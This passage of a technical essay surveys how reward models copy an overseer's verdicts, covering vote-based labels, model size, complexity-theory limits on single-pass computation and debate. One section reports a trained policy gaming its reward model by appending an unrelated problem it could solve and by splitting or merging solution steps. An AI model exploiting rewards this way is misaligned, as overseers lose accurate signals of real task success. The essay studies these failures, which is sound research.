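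The second task gave the opposite result. The model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it. The teacher's accuracy was 77.2%, against 56.1% for direct answers, and the student's was 75.7%, even though the researchers again took a vote among the teacher's answers, on 20,000 training questions. The question has only two possible answers, so a mistake that the teacher tends to repeat can win the vote as easily as the correct answer. Most verdicts that reward models learn from also have two possible values, so a developer should not expect a vote among an overseer's verdicts to work as it did on the letter task.

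The remaining task tested a known bias, the tendency to go along with the user. The questions were trivia with a hint added, such as asking who the father of Christopher Robin was and suggesting Roald Dahl. Llama-2-70B-chat answered 51.6% of the hinted questions correctly and 73.8% of a smaller set without hints. The teacher first rewrote each question to leave out the user's opinion, which raised accuracy on hinted questions to 76.0%. The student learned from the consensus of 20 such answers and reached 81.3% without rewriting the questions, using 56 tokens per answer where the teacher used 147. It also did better than the teacher on the questions without hints, 78.6% against 69.3%, although there were only 50 of these.

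In all three tasks the student wrote between 25 and 56 tokens on average, so it may have done some of its work while writing. The judge that outputs four tokens is much closer to a scalar reward model, so it is stronger evidence for compression.

### Sixteen verifications voted into one label

Rahman and colleagues applied voting directly to reward models, with a larger overseer and a smaller student. The 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B then verified each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. Each time, it marked every step as correct or incorrect and gave its reasons.

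Each step's label was the majority verdict of the 16 verifications. The researchers then randomly picked one verification that matched the majority on every step and used it as the training example. The reward model, which also started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, therefore saw only one verification from each set of 16.

The reward models were trained with three output formats. The first gives only a final yes or no on whether the solution is correct. The second marks each step and then gives the final verdict, and the third writes its reasons before marking each step. The two formats that mark steps were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step. A model must either identify that step or conclude that there is no error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that accepts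 everything scores zero.

| How the 32B verifier produced the labels | F1, step verdicts only | F1, reasons and step verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, which the verifier then criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 verifications, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then criticism and revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 verifications, vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
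| Verification with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Before this training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 when prompted to find errors. Training on one verification per solution raised the score by nearly 12 points, and voting on every step added another 3.6. Voting used 16 times as much computation on the same number of solutions. The same computation might have helped as much if the verifier had judged 16 times as many solutions once each, because a reward model also averages over noisy labels as it trains, but the experiment didn't test this.

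To check the labels, the researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the verifier's verdicts. A single verification agreed with them on 76% of steps, and a majority vote of 16 verifications agreed on 89%. If the verifier's errors were independent and equally likely on every step, the vote would have been right almost 99% of the time. Most of the remaining 11% must therefore be steps where the verifier repeatedly makes mistakes or the researchers were wrong, and voting can't correct either problem.

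Giving the verifier the correct final answer helped less than having it repeat its check and vote. Its student scored 1.1 points lower with the answer than with voting. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer distracted the verifier, which tended to pass flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and to reject sound steps when it was wrong.

### How much the student lost

These results do not show how closely the 14B reward model copied its overseer, because Rahman and colleagues give no ProcessBench score for Qwen3-32B. The nearest substitute is QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model of the same size from the same developer. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists its score as 71.5. If Qwen3-32B did about as well, the best student scored about four points below a single run of its overseer, and probably further below a vote of 16 runs. Even then, the scores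 would measure accuracy, not how often the student and its overseer reached the same verdict.

Another run allows a closer comparison because the same 14B model wrote the solutions, verified them and was the starting point for the reward model. As a prompted critic, it had scored 52.2. A reward model trained on its single verifications scored 61.8, and one trained on its step-by-step votes scored 65.1. The prompted score may understate the verifier's ability, since the verifier worked with different instructions. Still, the reward models seem to have outperformed the verifier they learned from, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

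Replacing the 14B verifier with the 32B one improved the reward model by 2.1 points without voting and 2.4 with it. Voting improved it by 3.3 points with the small verifier and 3.6 with the large one. In this experiment, removing the overseer's noise helped the reward model more than switching to an overseer over twice the size.

### From ProcessBench to a trained policy

Rahman and colleagues then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems. The reward was the final yes-or-no verdict, provided the solution had the right format. They measured the policy's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems: MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition.

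| Reward | Average accuracy on the three test sets |
|---|---|
| Random, unrelated to correctness | 29.67% (no change from the start) |
| Reward model that gives only a final verdict | 33.53% |
| Reward model that marks each step | 34.0% |
| Check against the correct final answer | 38% |
| Reward model that writes reasons and marks each step | 41.13% |

Training with a reward model that was never given a correct answer produced a better policy than training with rewards based on checking against the correct answers. A reward model that evaluates the steps can give no reward to a solution that reaches the right number through a wrong argument.

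The ranking of the reward models also reversed between ProcessBench and training. On ProcessBench, the model that marked steps without giving reasons scored 67.5, and the one that gave reasons scored 65.7. In training, the one that gave reasons was ahead by 7.1 points. Rahman and colleagues credit the "richer feedback" in the written reasons, but the policy received only a yes or a no. More likely, writing the reasons made the final verdict more reliable, while the ProcessBench score depends mostly on finding the exact step where an error begins.

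The size of this reversal depends on how the researchers scored the policies. When each policy gave its single most likely answer to each problem, the version with reasons averaged 45.1% on the same three test sets and the other version averaged 42.1%, and they differed by one problem out of 30 on each AIME set. With 16 sampled answers per problem, the averages were 44.3% and 37.5%, a gap of about 7 points instead of 3.

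The policy also learned to earn rewards without solving the assigned problems. Before the researchers restricted the format, it learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. With the two reward models that mark solution steps, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. The verdict-only model lasted until about step 400 and then failed suddenly. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it stopped the exploit.

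Two other exploits came from the way the researchers turned step marks into a reward. When the share of correct steps counted for 40% of the reward, the policy split simple sums into many trivial steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39 over 190 training steps. When another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. A better formula would prevent both exploits, but the appended problems succeeded because the verdicts themselves were wrong, on answers unlike anything in the 64,000 training solutions. It is unknown whether the 32B verifier would have made the same mistake.

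Voting was useful here because it labelled a fixed sample. When the researchers instead rewarded the policy during training for matching the most common answer among its own 16 solutions, accuracy at first kept pace with training that checked solutions against the correct answers. It collapsed after 150 steps, once the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### How much the size of the reward model matters

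Developers have long used reward models much smaller than the policies they train. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was 29 times the size of the reward model. People preferred the smallest policy's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the reward model was good enough to be useful. However, its overseers were people judging everyday requests, and the comparison doesn't show how much a larger reward model would have helped.

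Few studies directly measure how fidelity varies with model size. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares the verdicts of many models with those of Claude Opus 4.6 on answers to HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Among Qwen3.5 models, agreement was 85.0% at 9 billion parameters, 85.5% at 27 billion, 88.2% at 35 billion, 82.2% at 122 billion and 88.2% at 397 billion. Chance alone would produce about 52% agreement. The figures show no trend with size, and they are consistent with a test of only about 110 verdicts, in which three percentage points are about three verdicts. None of these models had been trained on Claude's verdicts, so the figures measure how often two capable judges agree before any distillation.

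The best evidence on how size affects trained reward models comes from a family of models that differ in little else. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million comparisons, with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives their average score on seven benchmarks and their scores on two categories of one of them, *RewardBench 2*.

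| Base model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

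Larger models did better throughout, but the choice of base model mattered as much. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama model scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen model, a wider gap than the one between the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models. The quality of the verdicts mattered too. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged higher than the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8.

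Factuality scores rose by 21.6 points from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, while mathematics scores rose by only 5.4. We would expect this if the main advantage of larger reward models is that they can store more facts. The Llama models fit this pattern less well, since their factuality scores rose by 23.7 points and their mathematics scores by 18.0.

Larger models were also less swayed by style, a known bias. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, includes pairs in which the style favours the worse answer. The smallest Qwen model scored 90.3% when style favoured the better answer and 54.8% when it favoured the worse one. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.9% and 70.1%, and the Llama model of the same size scored 97.0% and 86.5%.

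Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the overseer has better tools. Annotators judged comparable sets of answer pairs in three ways, and the researchers used each set of judgments to further train a reward model that initially scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they had notes on what a good answer to that question should contain. It rose to 74.2 when they followed a full protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code for programming questions. The reward model cannot search or run code, yet it judged new pairs better after learning from people who could. The test does not show whether it improved by storing facts or because more accurate labels help in general.

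Zhang and colleagues compared two sizes of a generative reward model that checks mathematical solutions step by step. On ProcessBench, the version with 4 billion parameters scored 74.3 and the one with 14 billion scored 75.8. Both versions, trained only on mathematics, were also tested on finding the first mistake in records of AI agents doing household, shopping and research tasks. The small model succeeded 47.0% of the time and the large one 54.0%. The extra size helped little on the kind of answer the models had learned to judge, and considerably more on an unfamiliar kind. A policy may also produce unfamiliar kinds of answers as it changes during training.

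Accuracy rose least regularly with size where the verdict depends on reasoning. On the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, the four Qwen reward models, from smallest to largest, picked the better answer 66.3%, 69.4%, 64.3% and 67.3% of the time, although the largest is 13 times the size of the smallest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model of Liu and colleagues scored 75.5% on these questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, scored 89.8%. The Llama model beat o3-mini on knowledge questions, 76.6% to 67.5%, but trailed it on coding, 78.6% to 100%, though the coding test appears to have only 42 pairs.

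## Verdicts that need computation the reward model cannot perform

Training can store facts and fixed procedures in a reward model's parameters, but it cannot always store the results of work that the overseer must do separately for each answer.

### Serial steps, search and missing information

A verdict can depend on a long chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before. Suppose an answer states how much stock a warehouse has left after 200 orders, where each order affects which later ones the warehouse can fill. The overseer works through the orders one at a time. Extra processors would hardly help, because the outcome of order 150 depends on the 149 before it. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and a scalar reward model runs them only once to produce its score.

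A verdict can also depend on searching through many candidates. To confirm that a delivery route is the shortest possible, the overseer has to rule out every shorter one. The candidates can be checked in parallel, so a reward model's search is limited by its size and not, like a long chain of steps, by its depth. But there may be too many candidates to check. Thirty yes-or-no choices give about a billion combinations, and sixty give about a billion billion. Better methods reduce the number, but for many problems the work still grows exponentially even with the best known methods.

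Missing information is a different problem, because no amount of depth or size makes up for it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that nobody reveals, about which a debate is useless. Suppose the overseer saw the coin and the reward model sees only the answer "The coin landed heads". Let $q(x,y)$ be the share of cases with question $x$ and answer $y$ that the overseer approves. The highest fidelity that any reward model can reach from the question and answer alone is

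$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(q(x,y),\,1-q(x,y)\big)\big]$$

If only the overseer sees how a fair coin lands, the reward model can match its verdicts on the result at most 50% of the time. If the overseer looks up customers' accounts and finds that 80% of answers saying "Your refund has been issued" are true, a reward model that cannot see the accounts can match at most 80% of the verdicts on those answers. The only way to raise that limit is to show the reward model the account, because adding parameters or training on more verdicts does not supply the missing information.

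Unlike a verdict that depends on missing information, a verdict that requires serial steps or search is determined by the question and answer, so a sufficiently powerful reward model could work it out. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, helps specify how powerful the model would have to be.

### The argument from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input, $n$. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. For an input of 100 symbols, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$, which grows exponentially, is about $10^{30}$. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows polynomially. The argument uses four classes of problem, and each contains those above it in the table.

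| Class | Problems it contains | System in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Solvable by a circuit with a fixed number of layers, however long the input | One forward pass of a transformer |
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | A transformer that writes out its reasoning |
| NP | A proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time | A judge who sees a proposed solution |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes | A judge who hears a perfectly played debate |

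*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that TC⁰ circuits can simulate a single forward pass of a transformer, assuming that the numbers inside the network have a precision of about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least (or at most) a set number of their inputs are 1. As inputs grow, the depth must stay fixed and the number of gates may grow only polynomially. The main operation in each transformer layer, attention, takes a weighted sum over all the tokens. Threshold circuits can add many numbers in a fixed depth, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the total depth stays fixed too. The proof treats the transformer as a classifier that reads the input and returns yes or no, which also describes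 a scalar reward model with a cut-off.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, such a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations in one pass. It can check a proposed solution, since that takes only multiplications and additions that can run in parallel.

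A reward model that writes before it scores can store intermediate results in its tokens and read them in later forward passes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain depends on how much the model writes. With about $\log n$ tokens, where $n$ is the input length, a transformer gains little. With about $n$ tokens, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. The warehouse example has this form if the number of possible stock levels is fixed. With a polynomial number of tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. These results assume a slightly modified transformer, and they show that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them.

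The last step is about the overseer. To describe debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no. One debater, Alice, tries to get a yes and the other, Bob, tries to get a no. Alice wins a question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement $x_0$, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge says yes in the end. Every problem in PSPACE is known to take this form for some $H$ and some polynomial number of turns. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

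For example, Irving and colleagues consider the number of primes below a large number. Suppose Alice gives a count of the primes below $2^{30}$, about a billion. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 30 splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge reaches a verdict about a billion numbers by doing some additions and one primality test. A reward model that sees only the question and the answer "54,400,028" gets none of Bob's help in locating an error.

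Suppose an efficient reward model matched the judge of a perfect debate on every input. It could then solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time. Every problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into such a problem, so P would equal PSPACE. Nearly all complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no efficient reward model can match every verdict of a perfect debate, even if it writes out its reasoning.

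For a single forward pass, the conclusion holds without any conjecture. Problems in Merrill and Sabharwal's version of TC⁰ need only about $\log n$ memory, and polynomial memory provably solves strictly more problems. A concrete example of a problem beyond a single pass is the permanent, which for a grid of zeros and ones counts the ways to pair each row with a different column so that every chosen cell contains a 1. Such counting problems are in PSPACE, so a perfect debate can settle them. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a proof by Allender that the permanent lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC⁰, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that a transformer with fixed parameters stays inside that stricter version. No such transformer can therefore compute the permanent for grids of every size in a single pass.

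In practice, the weakest part of the argument is its assumption of a perfect debate. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and they do not expect trainable debaters to solve everything in PSPACE. A debate between real models with limited computing time takes a feasible amount of computation, and a reward model allowed the same amount could in principle repeat it. But a reward model is meant to use much less. Even within P, theorists have proved that a machine allowed $n^3$ steps can solve problems that no machine limited to $n^2$ steps can solve. The problems in that proof are artificial, so it does not show which of an overseer's verdicts a reward model with less computation will miss.

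### Rare cases and stored answers

The limits above might not matter in practice, for two reasons. They are worst-case results, so they show only that an efficient reward model must fail on some input, and such inputs might be as rare as one in a trillion. They also concern large inputs and exact solutions, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, so a transformer might handle every input short enough to occur in practice.

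The other objection is that a trained model's parameters hold much precomputed information. Theorists call such information advice, meaning data that depends on the length of the input but not on the particular input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a shallow circuit can compute any function if it contains a table of the right output for every possible input, but such a table grows exponentially with input length. In the prime example, a reward model could memorise the count below $2^{30}$, but a table for every starting number up to $2^{30}$ would have about a billion entries.

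A polynomial amount of advice is more realistic. P/poly is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with that much advice, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) finds that transformers can solve all of them by writing polynomially many steps. Overseers can also have advice. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that debates can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly, the class solvable in polynomial space with polynomial advice, even when the judge looks at only about $\log n$ places in the transcript.

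The argument against efficient reward models therefore needs a stronger conjecture, that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, which is also widely believed. By a known theorem, if this conjecture were false, a debate of two statements could settle everything a long debate can.

A theorem from 1995 helps with both objections. In *Hard-core distributions for somewhat hard problems*, Russell Impagliazzo proved that if every efficient method makes at least a modest share of errors, the difficulty is concentrated on a particular group of inputs. In its usual textbook form, the hard-core lemma is about a function $f$ that gives a yes or no for each input of $n$ bits. Suppose that every circuit with at most $S$ gates is wrong on at least a share $\delta$ of all $2^n$ inputs. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a probability distribution $D$ over the inputs, giving no single input a probability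 above $1/(\delta 2^n)$, such that every circuit $C$ with at most $c\,\varepsilon^2 S/n$ gates satisfies

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(x)=f(x)\big]\le \tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. The limit on each input's probability forces $D$ to cover at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs. On inputs drawn from $D$, the smaller circuits do barely better than tossing a coin.

Suppose that for every distribution that meets the probability limit, some small circuit agrees with $f$ with probability above $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. In a game where one player picks such a distribution and the other picks a small circuit to agree with $f$ as often as possible, the minimax theorem then gives the circuit player one random mixture of small circuits that does better than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ against every allowed distribution. The inputs on which the mixture does no better than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$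 must make up less than a share $\delta$ of all inputs, because otherwise the other player could choose the uniform distribution over them. On all remaining inputs, a majority vote among enough circuits from the mixture is right. The vote is itself a circuit with at most $S$ gates, and it is wrong on less than a share $\delta$ of inputs, which contradicts the assumption.

To apply the lemma, let $f$ be the overseer's verdict and let the circuit be the reward model, with its parameters built in. The lemma covers every circuit of the given size, whatever information its parameters contain, so it already allows for stored advice. If no reward model up to size $S$ gets more than 95% of verdicts right, then $\delta$ is 5%, and smaller reward models do little better than guessing on some group of answers that makes up at least 5% of the total. The reward model in the earlier example, which was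 right on 99% of easy answers and 50% of hard ones, fits this pattern.

The lemma has two weaknesses as a practical guide. First, it guarantees near-guessing only for reward models far smaller than $S$. For inputs of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, they must be about 35,000 times smaller, because the vote needs about 35,000 circuits. Second, it assumes that errors are common. It does not turn a worst-case result into an average-case one, so the objection about rare cases needs a separate answer.

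For some problems, including computing the permanent, hardness in the worst case implies hardness on a noticeable share of random cases. Take a grid $A$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and do all arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime larger than $n+1$. Choose a random grid $R$ and consider $A+tR$ for $t=1,2,\ldots,n+1$. Each of these grids is, on its own, uniformly random. The permanent of $A+tR$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so its values at these $n+1$ points determine its value at $t=0$, which is the permanent of $A$. If a model is wrong on 1% of random grids with 20 rows, it gets all 21 values right at least 79% of the time, and repeating the procedure with new random grids makes the result nearly certain. A model that was 99% accurate on random grids would therefore give a reliable way to compute the permanent of every grid.

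The hard-core lemma applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, but it can be applied to each binary digit of the permanent's remainder. If the remainder has $k$ digits and every efficient model gets it wrong on at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, then there is at least one digit that every efficient model gets wrong on at least a fraction $\delta/k$ of inputs.

Few verdicts that developers care about are known to need computation the reward model cannot perform. Complexity theory can show only that an overseer's verdicts on essays or code changes might include some that do. Finding out whether they actually do requires empirical evidence.

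### Checking a cycle and deciding whether one exists

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. To check a proposed cycle in a network of 20 points, the reward model has to confirm that each point appears once and that the network has a link for each of the 20 moves. These 40 checks are independent, so a few layers could in principle do them all.

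Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each question described a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and each of the two answers listed the network's points in an order, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. They trained two kinds of reward model to score the correct answer higher. An explicit reward model is the usual scalar kind. An implicit reward model has no separate scoring layer and bases its score on how much more likely the trained language model is to write the answer than the original model was.

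| Pythia-1B reward model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs | Correct cycles written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 100% | 98.0% | not applicable |
| Implicit | 100% | 99.3% | 0 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. The implicit model judged cycles slightly better than the explicit one but could not write a correct cycle for any network, including those it had trained on. Razin and colleagues also prove that, in general, an implicit reward model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a fixed factor. Such a model will still almost never write a correct cycle if it almost never wrote one before training.

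No efficient method is known for deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there are about $6\times10^{16}$ possible round trips. A well-known method that saves partial routes needs roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps for $n$ points, which is about 420 million for 20 points and about $10^{34}$ for 100. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

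Suppose the policy answers "This network has no Hamiltonian cycle". A debate can settle whether this is true if the opponent is good at finding cycles. If the opponent finds one, the judge checks it and rejects the answer. If a perfect opponent finds none, the answer is right. A reward model that reads only the network and the answer must search for a cycle itself. The experiment does not test this, because every network in it had a cycle. Its result for checking cycles applies only when the answer includes the cycle or the overseer supplies it as a certificate.

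This problem also illustrates the objection about rare cases. A random network of 100 points where each pair has a 50% chance of a link almost certainly contains a Hamiltonian cycle, so a reward model that always approved "yes" would almost never be wrong. A reward model might therefore do well on a random test set without having learned to search. The weakness would show only if the policy's answers, or the questions it receives, came to include the special networks that are hard.

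### Arithmetic that did not survive distillation

Yu and colleagues, whose distilled judge outperformed its much slower teacher, also tried their method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that the model had to solve itself. The teacher, Llama-2-70B-chat, wrote out its reasoning ten times for each training question, and the researchers kept the most common final answer. This gave 7,461 questions paired with answers but no working. The student started from the same model and learned to give the answer directly. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, either from one attempt or by taking the most common answer from several.

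| Llama-2-70B-chat | One attempt | Vote of 5 | Vote of 10 | Tokens for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, eight solved examples in the prompt | 7.58 | 9.40 | 10.31 | 57 |
| Written reasoning, no examples | 52.77 | 57.54 | 59.44 | 270 |
| Written reasoning, eight worked examples in the prompt | 36.39 | 54.97 | 63.84 | 297 |
| Distilled student | 7.13 | 7.13 | 7.35 | 18 |

The student learned essentially nothing from the teacher's reasoning. With one attempt per problem, it solved 7.13% of the problems, slightly fewer than the original model solved when answering directly. Voting over ten attempts raised the teacher's accuracy by about 6.7 points but the student's by only 0.2 points, so the student's errors were not random ones that voting could remove.

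Errors in the training answers probably don't explain the student's failure. Only 56.81% of the answers were right, but in the letter-joining task a student trained on unfiltered answers from a teacher with 44.5% accuracy still reached 87.5%. The remaining explanations are that a model cannot carry out several dependent calculations in the few tokens the student wrote, or that it can, but 7,461 final answers are too little information for it to find the method. Yu and colleagues mention other work that removed the written steps gradually during training, which helped a great deal, although the results still fell short of models that wrote out their steps. At least part of the failure was therefore probably due to training.

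How this failure affects a reward model depends on whether the answer shows its working. If the policy writes only "72", a scalar reward model has to solve the problem to know whether 72 is right. If the policy writes six lines of working, the reward model can check each line against the lines it uses, in principle all six in parallel. The distilled judge's good results in mathematics are consistent with this, since the answers it compared included text to judge. When an answer shows no working, the overseer's verdict can depend on calculation that the student in this experiment failed to learn.

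### What models work out in a single pass

More recent experiments separate a model's capacity from what it learns in training. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models graphs in which several branches of equal length start from one central point. The model sees the list of links and the end point of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. No shortcut works because all the branches look alike, so the model has to trace the links back to the centre. The researchers could control the number of steps exactly by choosing the length of the branches.

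Each model trained on problems of a single length, and the only feedback was whether the first point was right. Reward models learn from verdicts in a similar way, with a label for the outcome and nothing about the steps. A small transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned in the same way, reached five. The researchers could test GPT-5.4 but not fine-tune it. With its hidden reasoning switched off, it reached five steps without examples and seven with examples in the prompt. The standard was lenient, since a model passed a given length if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches.

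Scale helped models handle more branches much more than it helped them follow longer chains. The small transformer failed completely on networks with ten branches, even at three steps, while a 7-billion-parameter model solved these perfectly. Adding layers to the small transformer did not let it learn longer chains. This resembles the distinction between search and serial steps, since a model needs more width to follow more branches at once and more depth to follow a longer branch.

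When the models wrote out the steps, they solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. A model trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on shorter problems could go beyond their training length, up to eight steps. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues discuss, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems handled at least 15 steps in a single pass. The ceiling of five to seven steps therefore mainly reflects what models discover from right-or-wrong feedback, rather than a limit of the networks themselves. In terms of the earlier error formula, much of the loss is a shortfall from training, but collecting more verdicts of the same kind may not remove it, since more data did not raise the ceiling in the open models.

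A reward model may also fail to combine facts that it knows separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and asking questions that required two facts together. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing anything down, but could succeed when one fact was real. An overseer might reject an answer because a contract names a certain supplier and that supplier has lost its licence. A reward model that learned each fact from separate verdicts might know both and still approve the answer. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o are old by now, and newer models may do better.

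Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate how much serial computation a model could do between writing one token and the next, whether or not it learns to use that capacity. They count the longest possible chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, their upper limits are 4,490 operations with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion, so the larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the limit. Doubling the text length adds just 20 operations to the larger model's limit. These limits are far above the seven steps of the branch-tracing test because each of those steps takes many elementary operations, and because a model may use little of its available capacity.

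Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) refined this measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They found that in openly available models, opaque serial depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth alone does not determine what a model can do in one pass, since GPT-5.4 outperformed GPT-4o on the branch task. But because depth has grown slowly, a scalar reward model is unlikely to gain much serial computation just by starting from a newer language model of the standard design.

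In a recurrent network, each token's internal state feeds into the next, so the longest chain grows with the length of the text as well as with the number of layers. With 60 layers and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chain has about 1,060 stages instead of 60. Some proposed models also feed their internal state back into the network as a substitute for written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues expect such designs to increase the depth greatly. A reward model with such a design could follow much longer chains without writing anything, and the TC⁰ limit for a single pass would no longer apply to it.

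## What the reward model outputs when it cannot compute the verdict

A reward model scores every answer, including those whose verdicts depend on a search or calculation it cannot carry out. For those answers, its best score is the average verdict across answers it cannot tell apart, as with the 100 look-alike answers that all scored 0.68. This holds even when the question and answer fully determine the verdict.

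*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case. Half of a population is certain to have some outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient method can guess which half a person belongs to much better than a coin toss. An efficient predictor therefore does best by giving everyone a probability of ½, although no outcome is random. A reward model can face the same situation when it scores claims that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle. If the overseer approves 60% of such claims, and the reward model can compute nothing that separates the true ones from the false ones, it does best by scoring them all 0.6.

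### A predictor that limited tests cannot tell from the overseer

In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that a predictor of this kind exists for any verdict, however complex. Let $z$ stand for a question together with an answer, and $g(z)$ for the overseer's verdict, between 0 and 1. Let $F$ be a collection of tests, where a test $f$ is any function that assigns each $z$ a number between 0 and 1. For every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a predictor $h$, with the same average as $g$, such that

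$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g(z)f(z)]-\mathbb{E}[h(z)f(z)]\,\big|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } F$$

Suppose one of the tests outputs 1 for answers longer than 500 words and 0 for the rest, and a fifth of all answers are that long. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average score of long answers can differ from the overseer's average verdict on them by at most 0.05. The same bound holds for any other group of that size that a test in $F$ picks out.

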